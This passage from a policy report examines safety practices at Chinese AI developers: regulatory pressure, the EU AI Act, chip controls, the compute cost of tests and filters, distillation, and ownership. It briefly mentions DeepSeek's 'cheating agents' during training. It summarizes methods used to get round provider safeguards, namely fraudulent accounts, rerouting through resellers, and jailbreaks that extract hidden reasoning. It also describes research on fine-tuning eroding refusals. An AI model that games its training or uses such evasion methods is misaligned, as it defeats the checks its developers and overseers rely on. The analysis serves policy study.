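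DeepSeek cooperated more with South Korea, suspending new downloads there in February 2025 while the country's privacy commission investigated. The commission found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to Volcano Engine, a ByteDance company, without their consent. DeepSeek stopped sending the prompts, let users opt out of having their prompts used for training, and added an age check. Downloads resumed in late April.

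The age check protects children to some extent, but the other changes concern data. The orders covered where data went and who had agreed to it, so DeepSeek could comply without changing how its model responded to requests for malware. The bans on government devices gave DeepSeek even less reason to change the model, since they included no safety test that a better model could pass.

Italy's competition authority came closer to addressing the model's behaviour when it investigated whether DeepSeek gave users enough warning about invented answers. It closed the case in early 2026 after the company promised clearer warnings. Such warnings help people who might believe a false answer, but they don't help victims of cyberattacks.

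Regulatory action against DeepSeek's app can leave users with fewer safeguards. An Italian who switches from the app to a downloaded copy of R1 stops sending data to China but loses the risk control system that DeepSeek runs on its own servers.

MiniMax has organised its business to make the same problem less likely. MiniMax says that it stores the personal data of Chinese and foreign users separately, and that its lawyers have confirmed that its current operations transfer none of this data between mainland China and other countries. The company's parent is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, and it has two major subsidiaries in Singapore. These arrangements help with foreign privacy law and foreign investors, but they don't affect how Talkie responds to teenagers.

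App stores seem to have had more effect on content controls. MiniMax says it has built their requirements into its internal reviews and has outside lawyers regularly check its products' functions and content. It also revised its rules on vulgar and infringing material and strengthened its system of software screening followed by human review. This is the clearest case of a Chinese developer tightening content controls while citing the demands of foreign gatekeepers, though Chinese regulators also object to vulgar content. The changes address content safety rather than frontier risk.

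Copyright holders have also put pressure on MiniMax. In September 2025 Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued it in California, alleging that Hailuo AI copied their characters. The lawsuit may have contributed to the new rules on infringing material, although MiniMax doesn't say it did. Studios have the money and the motive to sue over copied characters, but nobody is in a similar position to sue over a dangerous biology answer until after a disaster.

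### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that offer a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever they are based and whether or not they charge for it. Since August 2025 the developer of a new model has had to write technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A developer outside the EU also needs a representative there. If the weights are public and the licence is free and open, only the copyright policy and the summary are required.

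This exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers of these models have to test them (including with simulated attacks), reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against intruders. These duties cover frontier risk, unlike the orders against DeepSeek.

But the threshold suits Chinese developers, who train efficiently because they have fewer chips. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash uses 18 billion parameters at a time and was trained on about 30 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, its initial training took about 6 × (1.8 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 3.2 × 10^24 operations, or about a third of the threshold. Later training adds to this, though probably not enough to triple it. Z.ai says the model outperforms GLM-5.2, which was capable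 enough at hacking for CAISI to test in detail. A model below the threshold isn't necessarily exempt, because the European Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk based on its abilities.

Licence terms could also subject developers to more European requirements. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence doesn't count as free and open if it restricts use above a certain scale or requires a separate commercial licence for some uses. Kimi K3's licence seems to fail this test. According to Just Security, a company that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in total annual revenue needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. GLM-5.3's licence might fail too, because it requires a security review for companies with more than $10 billion in revenue. If both fail, Moonshot and Z.ai would have to give European regulators the full documentation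 and appoint a representative, because of terms that seem designed mainly to protect their sales.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains how a developer can meet these duties. Its safety chapter calls for a frontier safety framework. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. None of the eight Chinese companies was among the signatories the Commission announced in August 2025.

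DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have not published frameworks, but that doesn't prove the Act had no effect on them, since even signatories send theirs to the Commission and don't have to publish them in full. Still, there is no public example of a Chinese developer adding a test or a safeguard because of the Act.

The Commission's power to impose fines was due to start only in August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Z.ai's maximum would be €15 million, roughly a sixth of its 2025 revenue but only about a twentieth of its research and development spending in the first half of 2026. An order to withdraw a model from the European market would hurt more, though it wouldn't remove copies of the weights that Europeans had already downloaded.

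### Proposed American restrictions

American restrictions could cost Chinese developers far more than European fines, but whether they would improve guardrails depends on how the restrictions are designed. Just Security proposes using a Commerce Department programme on foreign information technology to stop American companies from hosting Chinese models or sending requests to Chinese APIs. One precedent is the department's June 2024 ban on Kaspersky's antivirus software. The ban was based on Russian law, which could force the company to help the intelligence services, and not on how well the software worked. If the department banned Moonshot on similar grounds, the company couldn't get the ban lifted by making its next Kimi model better at refusing harmful requests.

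The other precedent is a January 2025 rule on connected cars, which covers a category of technology from any company under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. The commentary suggests that a similar rule for AI could restrict particular models and uses based on test results. That would give developers a reason to seek good results, if a model with good results could avoid the restriction.

Of the proposals, voluntary testing standards would most directly reward better safeguards. Cloud companies and government buyers could later require models to meet them. The tests would cover jailbreaks, hijacking, hidden backdoors and ideological alignment with a foreign adversary. Any model that passed would count as safe, wherever it was developed.

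Under the last criterion, an American test would penalise Chinese developers for training their chatbots to respect "core socialist values", which they must do to file them at home. A developer could train a separate version for export, as Moonshot in effect did when it removed security material from K3.1 Pro. But the commentary's larger aim is to "degrade" China's AI developers, and a company that believes Washington wants it to fail has little reason to spend money on passing its tests.

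The restrictions already in force don't reward safety either. The United States has put Z.ai on its Entity List, which limits what American companies may sell to Z.ai but not what they may buy from it. The American coding tools Cursor and Windsurf have both integrated Z.ai's models. Graylin and colleagues report that Alibaba and Tencent are lobbying against the American lists that name them, and Chinese companies that plan to expand abroad often resist state investment because foreign customers and governments may hold it against them. Lobbying and avoiding state investment are reasonable responses to a national security dispute, but neither changes the models.

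### What Z.ai and MiniMax tell investors

Z.ai listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, and MiniMax listed there the next day. Both still depend heavily on investors' money. In the first half of the year, Z.ai lost about 2.2 yuan for every yuan of revenue, and MiniMax lost about three dollars for every dollar.

| Document | Z.ai | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Prospectus | Claims to take safety seriously as other countries understand it | Mentions legal risks from misuse of companion apps |
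| Report on 2025 | No safety section in the business review | Content moderation, privacy and app-store rules |
| Report on the first half of 2026 | Long section on safety, mostly about hacking | No mention of safety in the business review |

The prospectuses differ partly because the companies sell different products. A lawsuit over a teenager's relationship with a chatbot is an obvious threat to MiniMax, whose companion app had about 20 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025. MiniMax nevertheless writes optimistically in its prospectus about a future in which everyone has an AI companion, and ChinaTalk called the document "hilariously naive" about the social risks. The company also outsources its content moderation.

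MiniMax's annual report includes a sustainability report, which follows the stock exchange's guide. The company identified 24 issues that matter to its business, including waste management, responsible marketing and information security, but not dangerous capabilities. The nearest item is product responsibility, under which MiniMax describes reviews at each stage of a product's life and reports no recalls for health or safety reasons. The guide is meant for companies in any industry, and it doesn't prompt AI developers to disclose whether their models can write exploits.

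Z.ai's disclosures about safety changed within five months. In March, Zhipu's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* (2026), issued under the company's old name, reported customers in 218 countries and regions and exports of "sovereign AI" (national AI systems for foreign governments). Its business review had no section on safety. In August, the company told investors that it had tested GLM-5.3 with leading Chinese security teams, strengthened its review system against jailbreaks, and brought in outsiders to assess the model's most dangerous abilities before releasing the weights.

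The stock exchange can't have required this, because MiniMax reported under the same rules that month and wrote nothing comparable. Z.ai may have written it partly for foreign investors. The company had started preparing a listing in mainland China in 2025 but chose Hong Kong to reach more of them, according to ChinaTalk. A simpler explanation is that GLM-5.3's hacking ability became a selling point between March and August, and Z.ai could hardly advertise it without mentioning precautions.

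A statement to shareholders is more credible than one in a press release, because a listed company can face legal action for misleading investors. Z.ai told shareholders that outside parties, rather than the company, judge the balance between releasing a capability and reducing its risks. If Z.ai ignored a warning from those assessors, shareholders could cite this statement in court. But they would struggle to prove that it had misled them, because Z.ai didn't name the assessors or publish their findings.

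According to the announcement, all 2,436 vulnerabilities in Z.ai's public ledger had been found by the end of June, two months before the weights were released, and 1,097 of them were of medium or high severity. If Z.ai told maintainers promptly, they had much longer to fix them than the two weeks between the model's launch and the release of its weights.

Both companies are vaguer about foreign law. In its August list of principal risks, Z.ai warns of stricter AI regulation in China but names no foreign law, although it refers readers to the prospectus for more. MiniMax says it follows the rules wherever it operates and monitors AI regulation worldwide. Its high foreign revenue has made it attentive to privacy, copyright and app stores. There is no sign that this revenue has made MiniMax more attentive to frontier risk than Z.ai, which probably earned a much smaller share of its revenue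 abroad in 2025.

### Price, capability and free downloads

One objection to all these channels is that most buyers care about price and capability. Z.ai provided good evidence for this in August, when it offered GLM-5.3-Flash anonymously, as "Ox-Alpha", on OpenCode and OpenRouter, two services that give programmers access to many companies' models. Z.ai reported that it became the most used model on both within a week and processed more than 62 trillion tokens in six days. Its users couldn't have checked the developer's safety record, privacy policy or even nationality, because they didn't know who the developer was.

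These users were mostly programmers trying out a new model, and anonymous test models are often free. A hospital or a bank would hardly send patient records or account details to an unknown company. But programmers account for much of Z.ai's growth, and MiniMax also courts them, advertising that its M2.5 model can run continuously for an hour for one dollar.

Open-weight developers normally receive no payment for downloads, and they usually have no contract with the people who misuse the copies. They are therefore less exposed to foreign customers and courts than their popularity abroad suggests. For example, DeepSeek could lose all its app users in Italy while its models remained on thousands of computers there.

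Moonshot can still make money from downloads, since larger companies that host K3 need a separate agreement with it. Moonshot could use those agreements to require hosts to filter dangerous requests, which would restore some of the protection lost when it released the weights. The terms aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether it has asked any host to do this.

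## Compute shortages and training on rivals' outputs

A shortage of chips could also explain why some developers do less about safety than others. Chinese companies have too few advanced chips, the argument goes, so using them for safety work leaves less capacity for improving models and serving paying customers. If the shortage is what limits safety work, companies with more chips should test and disclose more.

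Chinese developers make a version of this argument themselves. Several people at the Shanghai conference told Graylin and colleagues that American chip restrictions leave labs with less computing power for testing, and that labs short of resources are more likely to cut corners. They want the restrictions lifted, so they have an obvious reason to say this. Their claim could still be true, depending on how much computing power safety work needs.

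### What safety work costs in chip time

Most testing is cheap. UK AISI estimated that one long run of GLM-5.2 on its simulated company network costs about $46. At that price, running 100 scenarios of the same length ten times each would cost about $46,000. Z.ai spent several thousand times as much, roughly €300 million, on research and development in the first half of 2026. Some tests cost far more, mostly because they need people. For example, testing whether a model helps a novice grow a virus requires recruiting novices and biologists.

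Unlike most safety tests, those that involve training a second model take a lot of compute. To compare K3.1 Pro with and without the security material, Moonshot presumably had to run part of its later training twice. Moonshot is a start-up that had run short of chips three months earlier, yet this test probably used more compute than any other safety test the eight companies have described.

Training a model to refuse also takes little computing. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3-Flash on about 30 trillion tokens. If it added a million examples of safe answers and refusals, each 2,000 tokens long, that would be 2 billion tokens, or one part in 15,000. Reinforcement learning takes more computing, because the model has to generate many answers and each has to be graded. Even if that took 100 times as much, the safety training would use less than 1% of the computing.

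Live filters are different because the company pays for them on every request. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token it reads or writes. If a customer sends GLM-5.3-Flash 1,000 tokens and gets 500 back, the model, with 18 billion active parameters, needs about

2 × (1.8 × 10^10) × 1,500 = 5.4 × 10^13 operations.

Now add the smallest version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion parameters, as both an input filter and an output filter. The input filter reads the 1,000-token request. The output filter reads the request and the answer together, another 1,500 tokens. The two need about

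2 × (6 × 10^8) × 2,500 = 3 × 10^12 operations,

which adds 5.6% to the cost of the exchange. The largest Qwen3Guard has 8 billion parameters and would add 74%. Both figures are probably too high, since chips get through text faster when they only have to read it. But a filter that rereads a whole conversation after every message would cost more.

Anthropic reported in early 2025 that one such filter, a set of classifiers against jailbreaks, raised the cost of running its model by 23.7%. About a year later, it reported that a redesigned version added only about 1%. A serious filter can therefore take up a noticeable share of a company's chips, unless the company has engineers who can make it efficient.

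### Chip controls in late 2026

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but it relaxed its policy in January 2026. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

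Chinese companies also got computing power by renting Nvidia chips that stayed outside China. A new rule that took effect on 19 November should, according to BIS (2026), stop companies from using remote computing to get round the existing restrictions. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China.

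Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 chips with the same rating, so a developer would struggle to train a flagship model in one place without exceeding the threshold. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

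The rule could deprive Chinese developers of a lot of computing power. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) cites an October estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that chips rented abroad could make up about a third of China's AI computing by the end of 2027. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay training Tencent's next models.

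Chinese chips can't yet make up for the shortage. People who work with Huawei's chips told Graylin and colleagues that the chips are about two generations behind the best foreign ones, and that companies still train their most advanced models largely on Nvidia chips outside China. Z.ai has trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Huawei hardware, but adapting a model to Chinese chips takes engineers' time.

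*Chipping Away at Chinese AI Risks* (Uren, 2026) reports that nearly every AI researcher two journalists met while touring Chinese labs in May complained of having too little advanced computing, both to train models and to run them. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said her company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute" and had to concentrate on efficiency instead (Fortune, 2026).

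#### Moonshot's full servers

Moonshot's compute shortage became public on 19 July, when it stopped selling new consumer subscriptions three days after launching Kimi K3. TechNode (2026) reports that requests in the first 48 hours after the launch far exceeded the company's projections and brought its computers close to their limit. "Our GPUs are feeling it," Moonshot wrote, as quoted in PYMNTS's *Moonshot Halts New Kimi K3 Subscriptions as Demand Overwhelms Compute*. Caixin's *Tech Brief (Jul. 20)* (2026) reports that Moonshot gave all its available computing to existing subscribers and planned to reopen sales gradually as it added capacity.

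A company short of compute has a reason to limit its use of filters. If a filter adds 5.6% to the compute each request uses, the company can serve about five fewer customers in every hundred. But removing it wouldn't have ended Moonshot's shortage, because demand exceeded the company's forecast by far more than a few percent.

Later evidence doesn't support the idea that the crisis led K3 to help the British and American testers build exploits that same week. UK AISI reported no refusals from K3.1 Pro in December either, five months after the rush, and Moonshot had had time to prepare that model.

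### Do the richest companies do more?

ByteDance and Alibaba have far more to spend than the start-ups. The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion* puts ByteDance's planned 2026 spending on AI infrastructure at more than 200 billion yuan. That is about $82 million a day, slightly more than MiniMax's revenue for all of 2025. Chan reported that Alibaba's capital spending was 50.5 billion yuan ($7.6 billion) in the July to September quarter, up 60% from a year earlier. Capital spending exaggerates the gap because start-ups mostly rent their computers, but no plausible amount of renting would close it.

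The November rule affects the large companies too. ByteDance has a $25 billion project in Thailand, one of five countries for which the rule adds a licence requirement on advanced chips. Alibaba warned that the rule could affect its data centres abroad. Even so, both companies will have far more computing power than Moonshot.

If computing power determined safety practices, the companies with more of it should do more safety work. There is some sign of this at Alibaba, which has a security team and safety staff within the Qwen team, and which built Qwen3Guard and released it for free. The pattern also roughly holds between countries, since the American companies at the top of the AI Safety Index have far more chips than the Chinese companies.

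A shortage of compute explains little of the difference in safety practices among Chinese developers. Alibaba disclosed no dangerous-capability tests for Qwen 3.5 Max and got the same F for risk assessment as Z.ai and DeepSeek. Z.ai and Moonshot, which are much poorer than Alibaba, have published more about their models' hacking abilities. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 resisted jailbreaks less well than Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Outside China, xAI runs some of the largest AI data centres in the world but still scored below Z.ai and Alibaba.

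DeepSeek fits the hypothesis least well. A single unit of its training system creates about three million sandboxes a day, and running all 869 tasks of the ExploitGym hacking benchmark would use 0.03% of that number. DeepSeek may be short of chips for training its next flagship, but it must have enough to run a hacking test, so it either chose not to run one on V4 or ran one and didn't publish the results.

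A weaker version of the hypothesis is still plausible. A test costs about the same whoever runs it, so it takes a larger share of a small company's budget. Managers also weigh a test against other uses of the same chips. If every team is queuing for chips, even a small test has to wait behind work that brings in money, unless someone senior insists on it. This could explain why a start-up skips a test it could afford, but not why Alibaba does.

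#### Staff and time

Chinese developers may be shorter of specialists than of chips. An engineer can download and run a hacking benchmark, but a biology test needs someone who knows which questions matter and can tell whether a protocol would work. A shortage of specialists could explain why Z.ai and Moonshot report hacking scores but no comparable biology results, and why Z.ai brought in outside security teams for GLM-5.3. But hacking tests also help to sell coding models, so companies might publish the same results even if they had enough biologists. A lack of specialists is also a poor excuse for Alibaba or ByteDance, which can afford to hire them.

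The time between releases is a more plausible explanation. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, CAISI published its detailed assessment of the model in July, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August. On that schedule, a company that waited a month for test results would lose about half of a model's time as its newest product. Z.ai therefore gave up more with its two-week delay than it might seem, though customers could apparently use the model in the meantime.

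Chip shortages may ease time pressure. If the November rule delays training, as Lau expects, companies will have longer between releases, which they could use for testing or for improving the models they already have. The next year should give better evidence on this than any interview, because the rule will reduce the computing power available to companies that rent it abroad. If their testing shrinks while their release schedules stay the same, the developers at the Shanghai conference were right.

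### Distillation as a substitute for chips

Developers can also cope with a compute shortage through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer sends the stronger model (the teacher) many questions and tasks, collects the answers and trains its own model (the student) to produce similar ones.

Training on a stronger model's outputs saves compute because the developer doesn't have to find good answers with its own model. Suppose the developer's model needs 50 attempts on average to solve a hard programming task, while the stronger model needs two. The developer pays API fees for those two attempts, which run on someone else's chips.

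Training on rivals' outputs also happens in the United States. Fortune reported that Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the early post-training data for its Inkling model. K2.5 has open weights, whereas the dispute between American and Chinese companies concerns closed models, whose owners restrict who may use them and for what.

#### The September advisory

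OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2026 that Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, were distilling their models on a large scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The White House made a similar accusation in April. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA named six companies in an advisory. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists the allegations.

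| Company | Alleged teachers | Alleged conduct |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Organised campaigns since late 2024 |
| Moonshot | Claude, GPT | Millions of exchanges from mid-2025, for Kimi |
| Alibaba | Claude, GPT-5 | Distillation in late 2025, for Qwen |
| MiniMax | Claude Code, among others | Extracting reasoning and reinforcement learning data |
| StepFun | Not specified | Copying reasoning and coding ability, late 2025 to early 2026 |
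| Z.ai | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus | Billions of tokens by mid-2026 |

The agencies described fraudulent accounts, requests sent through resellers that strip out identifying information, and systems that switched to another route when a provider blocked one. They also described jailbreaks that got a model to narrate the reasoning that its owner normally hides. If that is accurate, these companies employ people who are good at writing jailbreaks, so it is harder to believe that they lack the staff to try jailbreaks on their own models.

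The advisory calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, as CyberScoop quotes it. Even 10 billion distilled tokens would be only one three-thousandth of the 30 trillion used to train GLM-5.3-Flash, but a small set of excellent worked solutions can matter a great deal late in training, when a developer teaches a model to reason, use tools and refuse. The agencies also say that DeepSeek's famous $5.6 million figure for training costs leaves out what the company spent on distilled data. That may be so, but the omission matters to this argument only if the data was expensive, and AFCEA's *CISA Warns AI Companies of Malicious Knowledge Distillation Campaigns* reports CISA's view that distillation saves time and money.

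None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The embassy had called the April accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. Neither reply addressed the specific claims. The agencies were cautious about Beijing's role, writing only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

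Alibaba's presence on the list is a reason to doubt that companies distil only because they lack chips, since copying a better model saves money and time for a rich company too.

### What distillation does to safeguards

Because a model trained on a rival's outputs learns from text, it can copy the rival model's refusals but not a classifier that runs on the rival's servers and cuts off exchanges. American companies rely heavily on such classifiers for biology and hacking, so even a model that reproduced Claude's answers perfectly would lack part of Claude's protection.

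The teacher model's written refusals may not reach the student either. A developer that wants working solutions has good reason to discard refusals before training. If it keeps them, the student may learn to refuse similar requests, but only on subjects the developer asked the teacher about. A developer that collected mostly programming tasks would have few examples of the teacher declining to discuss pathogens.

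Training on distilled data can also weaken a student model's existing refusals, as can retraining on other harmless data. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues retrained a small version of Meta's Llama 2 on Alpaca, a public set of distilled data made up of ordinary instructions and answers written by an OpenAI model. The share of harmful requests the model complied with rose from 0.3% to about 16%. This experiment is close to the case discussed here, but it used a small, old model. Developers can also repair the damage by repeating the safety training afterwards.

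In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found that a model could pass on a trait to another model through unrelated data. They gave one model a fondness for owls and had it write lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists came to prefer owls too. But this worked only when both models started from the same base model or a very similar one. Kimi and Claude presumably don't share a base, so Kimi seems unlikely to pick up caution from Claude outputs that contain no refusals, or to pick up harmful traits in the same way.

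Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that distillation can strip away guardrails. Axios reported that the guardrails he mentioned keep a model's outputs "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", which is closer to content safety than to frontier risk. The word "strip" is also a little misleading, because the original model keeps its guardrails and the model trained on its outputs starts without them. The new model's developer decides whether to add its own.

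#### Missing knowledge

Filters on a model's outputs could also make models trained on those outputs less dangerous. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this could explain why K3 came close to the best American models on general benchmarks but fell far behind them at writing exploits. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks. If Moonshot trained K3 largely on Claude's answers, those answers would have included plenty of programming but very little exploit writing. The British and American testers had switched off the American models' filters, so they measured abilities that a developer training on filtered answers could hardly have copied.

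This is a guess, and nobody has tested it by training two student models, one on filtered answers and one on unfiltered ones. K3 may instead have been weaker at long, difficult tasks of any kind. If the explanation is right, the protection didn't last. Three months later, K3.1 Pro was good at writing exploits even without the security material. Models can evidently learn much of this skill from ordinary coding practice, because a computer can check whether a program works and the model can then try again.

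The filters on American models might limit Chinese models' knowledge of pathogens more than their hacking skills. A model can't grow a virus in a sandbox, so a developer has no equally cheap way to replace biology answers that a filter withheld. CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 can't settle this, because CAISI didn't check whether the model's answers were correct.

The American agencies recommend another defence, which could make Chinese models less safe. Companies would subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objects that ordinary customers suspected by mistake would get worse answers and never know. If the method works, a Chinese developer would also train its model on subtle errors and then publish the weights, and a hospital or software maintainer that downloaded the model would inherit those errors.

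Distillation may affect safeguards, but it doesn't divide the eight companies into careful and careless ones. The five that the advisory names include Moonshot, whose Kimi K2.5 was the hardest Chinese model to jailbreak in Tong and colleagues' tests, and DeepSeek, whose V3.2-Speciale was among the easiest. ByteDance, which the advisory doesn't name, ranked between the two. If Moonshot and DeepSeek both trained on Claude's outputs, they must have done very different things with their models afterwards.

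## Ownership, leadership and the organisation of safety work

Moonshot and DeepSeek may treat their models differently because their leaders care about different risks. This is usually called corporate culture, but the term is so broad that it could explain almost any difference. It is more useful when it refers to things outsiders can check: who owns a company, what its leaders say about risk, who is responsible for safety, and what its staff publish.

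Meinhardt and colleagues divide Chinese developers into start-ups and established technology companies. These developers can be divided more finely into four groups. DeepSeek is a research company that grew out of a hedge fund. Z.ai came out of Tsinghua University in Beijing and is now listed in Hong Kong. Moonshot and MiniMax began as start-ups with venture investors, though MiniMax has since listed too. ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are platform companies that had years of practice removing forbidden content before they trained chatbots.

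### Who owns the companies

Liang Wenfeng launched DeepSeek in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, according to Griessel (2026) in *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?* He kept control by leading the company's first funding round himself in 2026, as Jiang (2026) reported that June in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*.

In July, Graylin and colleagues called DeepSeek "partially state-owned". This was barely true at the time, because state investors had supplied only 2% of its first funding round. They supplied 27% of the second, which raised 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) in October. These figures come from The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, as relayed by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. The percentages are shares of the money raised, and the state's share of the company is much smaller.

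A November registry filing allows an estimate of that share. 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026) reports that 31 new investors joined a partnership that holds 17.265% of DeepSeek's operating company.

| Investor | Share of the partnership | Share of DeepSeek through it |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 9.57% | 1.65% |
| CATL, a battery maker | 9.57% | 1.65% |
| China Mobile, state-owned | 7.65% | 1.32% |
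| CITIC Securities, state-backed | 7.65% | 1.32% |

DeepSeek has not confirmed that this partnership holds the second-round money, but the reported figures are consistent with it. Tencent reportedly invested 10 billion yuan in that round. If that bought 9.57% of the partnership, the total would be about 104.5 billion yuan, very close to the reported sum. If state investors own 27% of the partnership, they hold 0.27 × 17.265%, or about 4.7%, of DeepSeek through it. The first round probably adds little to their stake.

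The new investors also have little formal power. Liang controls the company that manages the partnership, although that company has contributed only 0.0001% of the capital. He could therefore delay a model for safety reasons without the investors' agreement, but he could also ignore a warning from them.

The Chinese government doesn't need shares to influence DeepSeek. It can delay a filing, and Reuters reported in January 2025 that Beijing had told the company not to talk to the media without approval. The large state investment also came too late to explain DeepSeek's earlier conduct, because state investors had not yet put money into either round when DeepSeek released V4 without mentioning any test for dangerous capabilities.

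Ownership doesn't clearly distinguish the other companies either. Alibaba and Tencent both bought stakes in Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax in 2023 and 2024, and Tencent invested in both of DeepSeek's funding rounds. These companies' safety practices differ even though they have some of the same shareholders.

Some American developers have tried to protect safety through their ownership structure. Anthropic, for example, has a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and can choose some of its directors. The Future of Life Institute recorded no such arrangement at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud, which it lists simply as for-profit companies. If a safety test threatened a profitable launch at one of them, the outcome would depend on the people in charge.

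### Who does the safety work

| Company | Known organisation of safety work | Technical safety papers to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Safety Center with at least ten technical staff | 0 |
| Alibaba | Qwen team and group security team | 4 |
| DeepSeek | A head of AI governance; no safety team disclosed | 0 |
| ByteDance | Data and safety department | Not counted |

More is known about Z.ai because it answered the Future of Life Institute's survey. Its Safety Center works on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks, building classifiers and controlling the live service. The survey also listed five elements of an emergency response, and Z.ai said it had all of them:

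- it can return to an earlier model worldwide within 12 hours, and has tested this;
- it can quickly tighten safeguards or switch off a capability such as web browsing, and has tested this too;
- it held at least one live drill in the past year;
- it has a written plan, a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster;
- it has 24-hour contacts with government agencies for particular risks, such as biology or hacking.

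Z.ai provided no documents to support its answers, though the system they indicate would be impressive. OpenAI and Anthropic described their arrangements or linked to policies instead of ticking the boxes. The first two elements of Z.ai's system work only on its own service, not on downloaded copies.

Z.ai also described how it monitors the models its own staff use. It keeps records of every input and output for at least 30 days, checks them for abnormal activity, including unexpected behaviour by the AI, and changes suspicious outputs as they appear. This monitoring matters because a company's employees are usually the first to give a new model long, complicated tasks. DeepSeek and Alibaba have published no comparable plan, though DeepSeek's engineers restrict what agents can reach during training.

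The survey asked about a test that is especially relevant to open weights, in which a company trains its current model to excel at dangerous tasks to find out what someone else could make it do. Z.ai said it had done this for deceptive alignment (hiding its aims) and autonomy (acting on its own). It did not report doing so for biology or hacking, the abilities that someone with a downloaded copy would be more likely to want. OpenAI had tested both on its open-weight model gpt-oss and published the results.

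#### Alibaba, ByteDance and the others

Having both the Qwen team and the group's security staff work on safety is a good arrangement in principle, because the security staff have less reason to keep a model's launch on schedule. But Alibaba hasn't said publicly whether either team can stop a launch, and if the security staff can't, they can only advise.

ByteDance reportedly formed an AI data and safety department in August 2026. The department ranks alongside Seed, which develops the company's models, and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. According to TechNode, it grew out of a global data team set up in 2023. Its head, Wang Yinglei, used to oversee platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok.

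Concordia AI called this a "new safety department" in October, but the work TechNode describes is mostly about data. The staff find training data, generate synthetic data, clean it, set standards and evaluate quality. None of these tasks tests whether Doubao can help someone make a weapon. The department could still become important for frontier risk, because Moonshot and Alibaba both took their precautions against hacking by excluding some material from their training data. A department that controls ByteDance's data could do the same if its leaders wanted to.

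The infrastructure engineers who dealt with DeepSeek's cheating agents would probably not appear as safety staff on an organisation chart. Department names can therefore make ByteDance look more active on frontier risk than it is, and make DeepSeek look less active than it is.

There is less information about the other four. Tencent has a security group, Zhuque Lab, which publishes a free tool for finding weaknesses in AI systems. Moonshot did not say who could have stopped the release of K3.1 Pro. None of the four has survey answers to compare with Z.ai's.

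#### What staff publish and whether they can object

The paper counts in the table include research on subjects such as interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and tests for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic had 46 such papers and Google DeepMind 40. The gap between these two companies and the Chinese ones is large enough to be meaningful, but the difference between Alibaba's four papers and DeepSeek's zero is less informative. The count excludes model cards and papers about capabilities, so a safety evaluation attached to a paper on a new model, like DeepSeek's evaluation of R1, can easily go uncounted.

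Staff can also make a company safer by objecting to a risky decision. The Future of Life Institute scored companies' whistleblowing policies out of ten. DeepSeek and Z.ai got 0.0, Alibaba 0.5 and Anthropic 5.7. A company can score zero just because it has published nothing, and Z.ai skipped this part of the survey. But China has no legal framework for protecting people who report AI dangers, so a company's own policy matters more there than in a country with such a law.

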